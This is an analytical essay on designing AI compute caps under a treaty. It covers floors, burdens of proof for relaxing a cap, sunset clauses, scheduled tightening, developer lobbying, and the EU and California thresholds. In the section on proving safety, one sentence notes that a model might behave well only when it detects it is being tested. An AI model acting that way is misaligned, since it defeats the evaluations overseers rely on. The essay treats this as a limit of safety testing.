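A floor for a compute cap can be written in either FLOP or capability. The FLOP version is easier to enforce. For a treaty with a council, it might read:

> 1. The Council may not raise the cap above the lowest figure it has published.
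> 2. A repeal, a new exemption, a change in the counting rules or a later starting date counts as raising the cap if it permits a training run that the cap would have forbidden.
> 3. Within 60 days of publishing a figure, the Council may correct an arithmetic or drafting error in it.
> 4. If the tribunal finds that the Council lowered the cap by an improper procedure, the lower cap stays in force for 180 days so that the Council can adopt it again by the proper procedure.

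A court could apply most of this without knowing anything about AI. But the floor protects only a number, so a council can leave its cap unchanged while efficiency gains loosen it in practice, and still comply fully with the clause.

The clause also keeps the council from raising a cap it has lowered too far. Suppose the council assumes a tenfold annual gain and lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 over two years. It then learns that the true gain was threefold, so a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 would have held capability constant. The cap is now 11 times too strict, and the council can't correct it because the 60-day correction period covers only arithmetic and drafting errors. A strict ratchet can therefore make tightening harder, since members who foresee this problem will be reluctant to lower the cap quickly when they are unsure of the rate.

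### A floor written in capability

A capability floor avoids both problems but requires tests that everyone accepts. One version would be:

> The reference level is the capability of the best model trained within the cap before this treaty entered into force. The Council may not permit the training of a model above the reference level unless the party requesting the change proves that the probability of catastrophic harm is below 1%. The Technical Body measures capability with a published set of tests. Before replacing a test, it runs the old and new tests on the same models and publishes a conversion between them. While no valid set of tests exists, the Council may not raise the cap.

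Under this clause the council in the example could raise its cap from 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23, because that would not permit anything above the reference level. The 1% in paragraph 4 is based on the assumption, also used in the earlier examples, that the loss from an unsafe increase is 99 times the benefit of a safe one. The parties would have to negotiate their own figure.

The baseline has to stay fixed at the protection the cap provided when the treaty began. Under the reading of the drinking water law that the court accepted in 2003, the baseline is whatever protection the current limit actually provides. That works for a chemical, because a limit of 4 parts per trillion gives about the same protection every year. A compute cap protects less each year, so a clause that preserved only its current protection would allow all the losses up to that point.

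The tests are the weak point because benchmarks become outdated quickly. The Technical Body would have to replace them often, and each replacement is an opportunity to loosen the floor without admitting it. Air quality law has a precedent for policing such changes. In 1997 EPA switched its ozone standard from a one-hour measure to an eight-hour one. The D.C. Circuit (2009) held that, in implementing the new standard, EPA had arbitrarily eliminated a safeguard and violated the Clean Air Act's anti-backsliding provision. A court can compare two ways of measuring ozone because the gas hasn't changed, but two tests of AI capability may measure different abilities, and the conversion between them might hold for one family of models and not for another.

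Developers that want a higher cap also have an interest in their current models scoring poorly, because low scores make the cap appear stricter than necessary. Evaluators therefore need enough access to get the best performance they can out of a model, instead of accepting the developer's scores.

The most workable design seems to be a cap set in FLOP, which inspectors can enforce, and a floor defined by capability, which lets the council correct the FLOP number. If the parties can't agree on capability tests before they sign, a floor in FLOP is a reasonable start, provided they can replace it later.

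### What a request to relax should have to prove

Miotti's treaty requires "compelling evidence" of safety without defining it. A drafter can reduce the argument by listing what a request must contain:

- the grounds for the request, which could be that the cap is stricter than the reference level requires or that models above that level are safe;
- the new figure, with a forecast of the most capable model it would permit and the range of error;
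- at least two estimates of the efficiency gain, made by different methods, with the request judged on the one that implies the more capable model;
- test results for the best models under the current cap, from evaluators whom the applicant neither chose nor paid;
- if the request rests on safety, results from at least one model trained between the old cap and the new one under a special permit;
- a plan for preventing theft of the larger models, since lowering the cap again would not recover stolen copies;
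- the results that would lead the applicant to accept a return to the old cap;
- an estimate of what keeping the old cap would cost.

Whether the cap is too strict is mainly a question of measurement, which the council could decide in months. A claim that more capable models are safe needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could be irreversible. Applying one standard to both would make either simple corrections too hard or dangerous increases too easy.

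If the council will raise the cap only after seeing tests of larger models, and the cap forbids training them, the cap can be tightened but never relaxed. The special permit avoids this by allowing a larger model to be trained for testing. Because that model could also be dangerous, it should be only slightly larger than the cap allows, and inspectors should control the copies.

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to raise the cap. Developers hold most of the information about their own models and would profit from a higher cap, so they have both the means and the motive to produce the evidence, while states with no AI companies have neither. If objectors had to prove that a higher cap was dangerous, a developer could get the increase by publishing very little.

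Even a cooperative developer will find 1% hard to prove. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of trials needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, and about 3,000 to get below 0.1%. Those trials would show how often the model fails in the situations tested, but not that the chance of catastrophe is as low as 1%, because they could all miss the same problem. For example, the model might behave well only when it detects a test. The case will therefore depend partly on expert judgement, and the treaty should name the experts and require them to publish their estimates and reasons before the council votes.

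## What happens when nobody acts: sunset clauses and scheduled tightening

A council will often fail to agree on a new cap, because its members dispute the evidence or neither side has the votes. The default rule then sets the cap. The default also affects the votes that succeed, since members compare every proposal with what they will get if they reject it.

### How a bad default wins concessions

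*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local agency that wants the largest budget it can get and puts one figure to the voters, who can accept or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law fixes beforehand, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Each voter has an ideal figure and likes others less the further they are from it. A voter who would like to spend $10 million on schools may therefore approve $15 million if the alternative is no schools. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the agency can get them to approve.

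In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size shouldn't depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the majority will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the majority will approve a replacement so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

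The same reasoning applies to a compute cap. Suppose a treaty adopts a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and efficiency then triples every year. After two years, the member with the deciding vote wants a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would keep the permitted capability at its original level. This member dislikes a cap ten times too high as much as one ten times too low. Without a cap, developers would train with 10^27 FLOP. The table shows which proposals the member would accept under four defaults.

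| Default if no proposal passes | Lowest cap the member accepts | Highest cap the member accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap stays at 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Cap lapses | 1.2 × 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Cap falls threefold a year, to 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Cap falls tenfold a year, to 10^22 | 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Under a fixed cap, an official who controls the proposals and wants a strict cap can get 1.2 × 10^22, because the member finds that no worse than keeping the old number. An official who wants a loose cap proposes nothing. If the cap lapses unless renewed, the member will accept almost any renewal, so whoever writes it has great power to make the cap stricter or looser.

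A schedule that matches the efficiency gain removes this power, because the default is already what the deciding member wants. A schedule that lowers the cap too fast restores it. In the last row, an official who wants a loose cap can get 1.2 × 10^24, higher than the original cap, from a member who only wanted to hold capability constant. A member who feared loose caps more than strict ones would concede less, but the problem would remain. A drafter who makes the schedule steep as a precaution could therefore get a looser cap than one who matches it to the efficiency gain.

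The model assumes a single vote, well-informed voters and no rival proposals. If any member could propose a cap, competition between proposals should bring the result closer to what the deciding member wants. Letting more members make proposals is therefore a partial remedy for a bad default.

Oregon's school budgets later provided a test of the model. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget was often left with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The finding supports the model, although Romer and Rosenthal had proposed the model themselves.

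### Three places to put a sunset clause

A sunset clause changes the default on a set date. Drafters can attach one to the cap itself, to each increase in the cap, or to the council's power to amend it, with very different results.

| What lapses | What happens if nobody acts | Side it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| The cap | Training becomes unlimited | Relaxing |
| An increase in the cap | The stricter cap returns | Tightening |
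| The power to amend the cap | The number freezes | Relaxing, because efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap |

The American ban on assault weapons shows how a restriction can end through inaction. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and large magazines for ten years. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) records that Congress let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension to another gun bill, but then defeated the bill itself. The House did not vote on an extension, and the ban ended that September. Because of the sunset clause, the ban's opponents only had to keep a renewal from passing one house, whereas ending a permanent ban would have required getting a repeal through both houses and past the president.

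*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models this kind of vote and concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would return if the temporary policy lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. The House leaders of 2004 could accept having no ban. In a compute treaty, the key members would probably include the states with the largest AI companies, which might be comfortable with no cap.

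A lapsing cap can also favour tightening if the deciding members dread having no cap and a strict secretariat writes the renewal. Romer and Rosenthal warned of a similar effect when Congress was considering bills that would reset every programme's budget to zero for review every five years. They argued that the threat of a zero budget could help an agency get a larger one if most members wanted to keep its programme. A treaty shouldn't rely on this effect, because the threat fails once enough members are content to let the cap lapse.

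The main reason to accept a sunset clause on the cap is that the cap may not pass without one. Gersen argues that a temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass than a permanent one, but that continuing it at the sunset date is harder than blocking the repeal of a permanent law. A drafter who accepts a sunset clause can soften it by having the cap return to its previous level instead of disappearing. Gersen also gives an example of a temporary law that ended early, a bankruptcy law that Congress passed in 1800 for five years and repealed after three.

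A sunset on each increase instead favors the tighter cap. Suppose a council of 15 needs ten votes to raise its cap and eight to lower it. Opponents of a permanent increase need eight votes to reverse it, but if the increase lapses after a year unless ten members renew it, six opponents are enough to end it. The clause should return the cap to the level it would have reached without the increase, rather than to its previous level, because efficiency gains will have made the previous level looser in the meantime.

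However, models trained under the higher cap remain after it expires, and a known expiry date gives developers a reason to train them before then. The sunset therefore limits how many larger models a mistaken increase allows, but not how long they exist. A sunset on tightening doesn't have this problem. The 30-day emergency power in the two MIRI drafts works as such a sunset when the Director-General uses it to lower a cap.

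### The AI Act's time limit on the power to amend

The sunset clause in the EU AI Act applies to the power to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Article 97 gives the European Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews for further five-year periods unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the current period ends. The first deadline for an objection is around the beginning of May 2029, about six months after the Commission's report on its use of the power is due.

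The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left this period unchanged. The amended article gives the Commission powers under two other articles for five years from 27 July 2026.

The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so it will probably continue. If either did object, the Commission could no longer raise or lower the threshold, and any change would take a new law. A frozen reporting threshold would catch more models each year as training budgets grew, so developers would have more reason than safety campaigners to keep the Commission's power. If the threshold were a cap, the reverse would be true.

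A drafter can make the rule asymmetric by giving the council a permanent power to lower the cap and a five-year power to raise it. After five years, the council could no longer raise the cap unless the member states renewed that power. If they let it lapse, they could still restore it later on good evidence for a higher cap.

### Whether sunset reviews lead to real reconsideration

Supporters of sunset clauses also expect a deadline to make legislators reconsider laws they would otherwise ignore. Gersen finds this argument in Alexander Hamilton's defence of the US Constitution, which limits military appropriations to two years. Hamilton thought the limit would force Congress to debate the army in public each time it renewed the funding, and that a harmful majority would be harder to hold together over several votes than to assemble for one.

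Gersen believes that temporary laws have the advantage when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as it is with a compute cap. He concedes that renewal debates could be less thorough than a debate on a permanent law. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), Kysar rejects the claim that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

The best evidence comes from American states, which began putting their agencies and licensing boards under sunset laws in 1976. Under these laws, each body closed on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. For *The Status of Sunset in the States*, Stephens (1982) surveyed officials in all 35 states that then had sunset laws. The survey was for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 bodies, of which they closed almost one in five, changed one in three and renewed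 fewer than half with little or no change.

Many of the closures in those figures were easy, so the totals may overstate how much real reconsideration took place. When Mississippi reviewed 16 agencies in 1980, it found that only one was still functioning. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites survey counts of 271 closures by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, closures fell from about 45 a year to about eight, perhaps because the early reviews had removed the bodies nobody would miss. Florida closed 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones.

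More recent closure rates are lower if we exclude Ohio. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, compiled 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from after 2005, and found that 21% ended in closure. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounted for more than half of the reviews. Without Ohio, about 11% ended in closure. Alaska renewed all 17 of the bodies it reviewed and Connecticut all 12.

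A count of closures leaves out reviews that changed an agency without closing it. In a small sample of 15 reports that Baugus and Bose read, seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, and five to renewal without them. In a third of the states in Stephens's survey, agencies had improved their practices before a review. So the threat of closure seems to have some effect, even when renewal is likely.

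How well sunset reviews work depends largely on staff and time. A typical review in Stephens's survey took about 500 hours of work. In 1977, the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute each. Daniels reports that 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them by 1990, and that all but one of the 12 had legislatures with little capacity for such reviews. A later survey by the Center for Effective Government found that 32 states had adopted a sunset process at some point and half of them had dropped it. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they saved.

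The people who took part in the reviews were also unrepresentative. Most states reported an average attendance of 25 or fewer at their public hearings, and a third heard only from the licensed professions. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' recommendations. Those professions often had an interest in keeping their boards, since licensing can keep out competitors. AI developers would mostly want a cap to end, so if they were similarly overrepresented at a renewal hearing, the cap would be more likely to lapse.

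Unlike a licensing board, a compute cap that a legislature renews without thought becomes looser in effect, because efficiency gains let developers do more with the same compute. Periodic review therefore can't replace a default that tightens the cap as efficiency improves.

### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling and what came after it

The idea of an AI compute limit that falls over time goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2023), in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*. TIME published the essay on 29 March 2023, and it is better known as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Among other measures, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would be lowered over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. He didn't specify a starting number, a rate of decline or a body to decide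 them.

In November 2023, Aguirre proposed in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* hard limits on the computation used to run models as well as to train them. A falling limit on running models would need its own schedule, because efficiency in running models may not improve at the same rate as efficiency in training them.

Miotti wrote the ceiling into a draft treaty with an annual review. In the draft, he predicts that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, partly because of better algorithms and new ways of prompting models. The ceiling would presumably stay at 10^24 FLOP if a review ended without agreement, or if the parties never created the agency that is supposed to adjust it.

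The technical body in MIRI's November 2025 agreement is a more complete mechanism because it exists from the start. But under both drafts, somebody still has to decide on every reduction. Neither sets an annual reduction factor that applies if nobody acts, so the downward movement Yudkowsky proposed isn't yet the default.

### An emissions cap that lasted and a fee formula that didn't

Scheduled tightening has a long record outside AI. The EU's emissions trading system limits the greenhouse gases that power stations, heavy industry and airlines may emit. A company needs an allowance for each tonne and can buy or sell allowances. This limit falls automatically every year, and legislators have steepened the schedule several times. The annual reduction was 1.74% from 2013, 2.2% from 2021 and 4.3% from 2024, and a 2023 reform set it at 4.4% from 2028.

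In 1997 Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate formula to control what Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, spent on doctors. The formula set a spending target that grew roughly with the economy, after allowing for prices and the number of patients. If spending exceeded the target, doctors' fees were cut automatically unless Congress intervened. A cut of about 5% took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 to block or reverse later cuts, and repealed the formula in April 2015, when a cut of about 21% was due.

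The Medicare cuts grew because the formula compared total spending over many years with the total target. When Congress blocked a cut, later cuts had to recover the excess. By 2012 the required cut had reached about 27%. The default became so bad that even members who wanted to control spending voted to override it. As Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, this gave power to whoever wrote the override bill, and Congress regularly attached other health measures to these bills.

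The formula also gave individual doctors no reason to support it, because a doctor who ordered fewer tests received the same fee cut as one who ordered more. Under the emissions system, a company that cuts its pollution can sell its spare allowances, which are worth more when the cap is tight. Some companies therefore benefit from keeping the schedule, even while others lobby against it.

The systems also differed in who could propose changes. Only the European Commission can propose a change to the emissions law. The Parliament and a qualified majority of governments must then approve it, and the process usually takes years. In the US, any member of Congress could propose to block a fee cut, and a patch could pass within weeks. The EU's procedure makes steepening a schedule as slow as weakening it, but when the schedule is already tightening, delay mostly protects it.

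The emissions cap was also easier to meet at first. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies built up a surplus of about two billion allowances, so the early reductions cost them little, which may be part of why the schedule survived. A compute cap set just below the capability of existing models would restrict developers from the start.

In some ways a falling compute cap resembles the Medicare formula more than the emissions cap. A threefold reduction cuts the cap by 67% in one year, and the companies that lose most are few and well organised. But if efficiency really does triple, the burden is lighter than it was for doctors, because developers can still train models as capable as last year's, whereas doctors' costs had not fallen when their fees were cut. The burden would fall mainly on developers without access to the latest methods, which leading developers often keep secret.

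### Designing a schedule for a compute cap

A clause that takes account of both cases might read:

> The cap is 10^24 FLOP on the date of signature and falls threefold a year, in equal monthly steps. Each year the Technical Body measures the total efficiency gain since signature and corrects the cap for the following year. A correction may slow the fall or stop it but may not raise the cap. The cap stops falling at the lowest level that inspectors can enforce, initially 10^22 FLOP. Ten of the Council's 15 members may halt the fall for up to 12 months. After a halt, the cap falls by up to ninefold a year until it is back on schedule.

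The cap's starting value needs a date because efficiency improves while states ratify the treaty. If ratification takes 18 months, a schedule that runs from signature will have lowered the cap from 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^23 by the time the treaty takes effect. A schedule that runs from entry into force would start the cap at 10^24, about five times too high.

The cap should fall by a fixed ratio rather than a fixed amount. The EU's emissions law sets its percentage cuts against a fixed historical total, so its cap falls by about the same number of tonnes each year between reforms. A compute cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year would be at 7.5 × 10^23 after one year, more than twice the level needed to match a threefold gain, and would reach zero after four years.

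Lowering the cap monthly avoids a large drop on a single date. A cap that falls to a third of its level over a year falls by about 8.7% each month. With one annual step, the cap would be almost three times too loose the day before each reduction, and developers would rush to finish runs by then. The clause should also state which month's cap applies to a run that spans several months. Using the month the run ends is stricter, and developers can plan for it because they know the schedule in advance.

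This is what paragraph 1 does over four years, without any corrections:

| Years since signature | Cap (FLOP) | Days 16 H100 chips need to reach it | Effective compute permitted, true gain 3× | True gain 6× | True gain 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 730 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 | 1 | 8 | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 123 |

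The last three columns show effective compute as a multiple of what the original cap allowed. If the true gain is ten, the usual planning figure from the earlier estimates, the scheduled cap is 123 times too loose after four years. A fixed cap would be 10,000 times too loose, so even a schedule with the wrong factor is far better than none.

#### Correcting the annual factor

The annual measurement keeps the error from compounding. Let C₀ be the original cap and G the total efficiency gain that the Technical Body has measured since signature. The cap for the end of the following year is then

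C = C₀/(3G).

Dividing by G accounts for the gains so far, and dividing by 3 allows for the gain forecast for the year ahead. If the true gain is sixfold a year, the cap is 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, twice the correct level. The Technical Body then measures G = 6 and sets the next cap at 5.6 × 10^22, again twice the correct level. The error stays at a factor of two, instead of reaching 16 by the fourth year.

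The formula also works if the treaty's limits on algorithm research succeed. If efficiency stops improving at signature, G stays at 1 and the cap remains at 3.3 × 10^23 after the first year. That is three times stricter than necessary, and paragraph 2 leaves any increase to a Council vote.

To measure G, the Technical Body could try each year to match a fixed reference model with as little compute as possible. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which is cheap for a treaty organisation. The test would miss methods that developers keep secret, so the measured gain is more likely to be too low than too high. The Technical Body should publish the gain but not the training recipe, which would show everyone how to get more capability under the cap.

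Efficiency estimates are noisy, so the clause should limit how far one measurement can move the cap. It might treat any annual gain below 1 as 1 and any gain above 10 as 10 until a second team confirms the result. If the Technical Body produces no measurement, the cap should keep falling threefold. Otherwise a government could stop the schedule by blocking the Technical Body's budget.

#### Where the schedule has to stop

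The lowest cap that inspectors can enforce depends on how quickly they can find a hidden cluster of 16 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. If they need 60 days, the cap should stop falling at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which a threefold schedule reaches in just under two years and four months. If the true efficiency gain is sixfold, the corrections described above would take the cap below that level sooner, during the second year.

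The treaty also needs a default for when the schedule runs out, because a cap that has stopped falling starts to loosen again. One option is to require the parties to monitor smaller clusters from that date unless they agree on something else, which they would have to negotiate beforehand.

The reporting threshold should have its own stopping point, because it starts a hundred times lower than the cap. MIRI set it at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident, but they soon would if it fell threefold every year.

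#### What it should take to halt the schedule

If halting the scheduled reductions takes ten votes, six members can keep them going. This has the same effect as requiring ten votes to raise a cap that keeps pace with efficiency gains, because halting the reductions allows more capability. If a simple majority could halt them, requiring ten votes to raise the cap would protect its numerical value but not the level of safety.

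The Council should be able to vote only to halt a scheduled reduction and keep the cap at its current level. If it could set any cap instead, an official who controlled the proposals could use an overly steep schedule to win a much higher cap, as in the last row of the first table.

The Medicare formula shows why the treaty must specify what happens after a halt. If the cap returned to its schedule at once, a one-year halt would make the next year's reduction ninefold, and three one-year halts in a row would make it 81-fold. Members would be tempted to keep voting for halts, just as Congress kept blocking the growing fee cuts. If the schedule instead resumed from where it stopped, each halt would loosen the cap permanently. Under paragraph 4, the cap falls at up to twice the normal rate on a logarithmic scale, so it takes one year to make up for each year of halt.

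## Pressure from developers to raise the limits

A council that can raise a threshold, or halt a scheduled reduction, will hear mostly from companies that want it to do so. Mancur Olson explained why this happens in general in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a policy hurts a few people a lot and helps many people a little, each of the few has a reason to fight it but hardly anyone else has a reason to defend it, even if the total benefit is greater than the total harm.

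Suppose a reporting threshold costs five developers €20 million a year each, and 450 million people each value the added safety at €1 a year. The public gains €450 million a year and the developers lose €100 million, so the threshold is worth keeping. But if a €5 million campaign could remove it, any one of the developers would gain by paying for the whole campaign, while a citizen who spent an hour writing to the council to defend it would give up more than the threshold is worth to them.

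Compute thresholds make this imbalance worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists as one advantage of using compute that it tracks cost, so the rules fall on the developers with the most resources. Those developers can best afford to comply, but also to lobby for higher limits.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) examines lobbying over the maximum weights that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them for freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks were less of a threat. But limits were also higher where more of the roads had good surfaces,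 which is a sound engineering reason to allow heavier trucks. It was therefore impossible to tell from a state's limit alone how much of it was due to lobbying and how much to the roads.

The railways lobbied for a stricter limit, and some AI developers could have a similar motive. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a company whose models all exceed 10^26 would keep its duties while some competitors lost theirs. But most large developers also release smaller models, so they would usually gain something from the increase too.

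### What developers know that regulators don't

Developers may also be right that a threshold is too low, and they have the best information on the question. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The researchers based much of their own guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees. A regulator that refused to talk to developers would lack much of the information it needs to set a threshold.

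Developers choose what to disclose to the regulator. A company that finds its older models harmless will report it, but one that has discovered how to get the same capability with a fifth of the compute has a strong incentive not to. So if a regulator hears ten arguments for raising a threshold and none for lowering it, this is weaker evidence for raising it than it seems. The regulator would do better to ask every developer for the same data, such as the compute and test scores of each model it has released, than to invite arguments.

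Some of that data is fairly easy to check. Besides counting chips and hours, a regulator can estimate a language model's training compute from its design:

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active at each step and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, Erben and colleagues report, the chip-based and design-based estimates typically agree and differ by a factor of two at most. That is accurate enough to show that a model is far above a threshold, but it won't settle a dispute about one that is close.

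Efficiency gains are much harder to check. The most direct way is an ablation study, which compares a model trained with a particular improvement to one trained without it. Erben and colleagues call such studies prohibitively expensive for outside researchers and ask whether the authorities could fund their own. Without such studies, a regulator depends on developers for the main figure that would support a lower threshold.

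### The European Union's threshold of 10^25

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Of the two technical developments that Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act mentions, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper compute lets more models cross the threshold.

The Act's definitions support raising the threshold. A model has "high impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and a threshold that had grown at the same rate since late 2023 would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. If the aim is instead to catch every model with the capabilities that seemed risky in 2023, a threefold annual efficiency gain would have lowered the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23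 FLOP over the same period. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and it is unclear from the Act which aim applies.

Lobbying to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. According to the Bundestag's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2025), an organisation sent the German economics ministry a paper on 23 June 2025 titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The paper asks for the threshold to be raised from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August. It argues that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the law intended.

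Five weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, supported revising the threshold and also giving developers a way to rebut the presumption that a large model poses systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the threshold out of its broader reforms to simplify EU digital law.

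In October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, published six studies by outside experts that it expected to inform policy. One, by Erben and colleagues, also recommends 10^26. The study gives their opinions, not the Commission's, but they were not writing on behalf of a developer, so their agreement is evidence that the request had merit. The two documents differ on nearly everything else.

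| | Lobbying paper, June 2025 | Erben and colleagues, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Main reason | The law catches less capable models than intended | Regulators can examine only a limited number of models |
| Compute used to make synthetic training data | Don't count it | Lean towards not counting it, but note that the Act's recitals list it |
| Compute used to modify an existing model | Stop adding it to the original model's total | Count compute that directly updates the model, with exclusions only on clear criteria |
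| Later changes | Rely more on capability tests as they improve | Review the threshold twice a year |

The lobbying paper also proposes an easier test for modified models. Under the draft code of practice it discusses, a company that modifies a model already covered by the code can skip some safety work if the new version does not outscore the original on any leading general capability benchmark. The paper would require this only for a majority of relevant categories, of which it lists six. A modified model could improve in two of them, such as software engineering and acting autonomously, and still pass the benchmark test. Other conditions in the draft might still disqualify it, including one against changes meant to increase general capabilities.

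#### Whether a small staff justifies a higher threshold

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their case rests largely on the regulator's capacity. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On the median forecast given earlier, 77 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of that year and 24 would exceed 10^26. The unit would have about one employee for every two models at the lower threshold and three for every two at the higher one.

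Limited staff is a good reason for the regulator to examine fewer models closely, but a weaker reason to release the rest from their duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers do most of this work themselves, and the regulator can read an incident report without first evaluating the model. A second threshold at 10^26 for close examination would save staff time and leave the duties in place above 10^25. Governments that want a higher threshold can also strengthen the capacity argument by refusing to pay for more staff.

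A rebuttal mechanism would be more precise than raising the threshold, since it would exempt only models whose developers produce evidence. Article 52 already has a narrow version, which lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. If the developers of all 53 models between the two thresholds applied, and each case took two officials a month, the work would take about nine people a year, or a quarter of the unit. That seems manageable, particularly as a developer could cover similar models in one application. But the unit would have to be able to reject weak cases, or the mechanism would have the same effect as raising the threshold, only more slowly.

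#### What the Commission has done

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) reported on an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This should worry supporters of a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues say the threshold doesn't need to be perfect because the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below it, but designation depends on having usable criteria.

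By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the systemic-risk duties on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, stronger powers to investigate. No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold by December.

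About eighteen months of requests from industry, two large member states and independent experts did not change the limit, so concentrated interests do not always win. Inertia probably explains much of this, and it worked against developers here only because the limit is a reporting threshold and not a cap.

### What happened to the thresholds in American bills

Amendments to California's SB 1047 changed the bill's threshold without changing its compute figure. Early versions of the 2024 bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. As algorithms improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less compute, much as scheduled tightening would. Legislators later removed that test and added a condition that the training compute must cost more than $100 million. In the final version,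 a state agency could reset the compute figure from 2027, but the cost condition could change only with inflation.

At the chip speed used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 28 million hours on an H100. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $56 million, so the law would not have covered it. A run would have to reach about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. The agency could have moved the compute figure in either direction, but at that price lowering it to 10^25 would have covered no additional models, while raising it to 10^27 would have exempted some. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would also have exempted larger runs without any amendment.

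Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and these changes went in the direction they would have wanted. But legislators also wanted to reassure universities and start-ups that the law wouldn't reach them, and a cost condition does that quite well. As with Stigler's trucks, the result is consistent with both industry pressure and a legitimate policy aim.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection seems to support covering more models, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and added a $500 million revenue test. SB 53 has no cost condition, so a training run of 10^26 counts however little it costs, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

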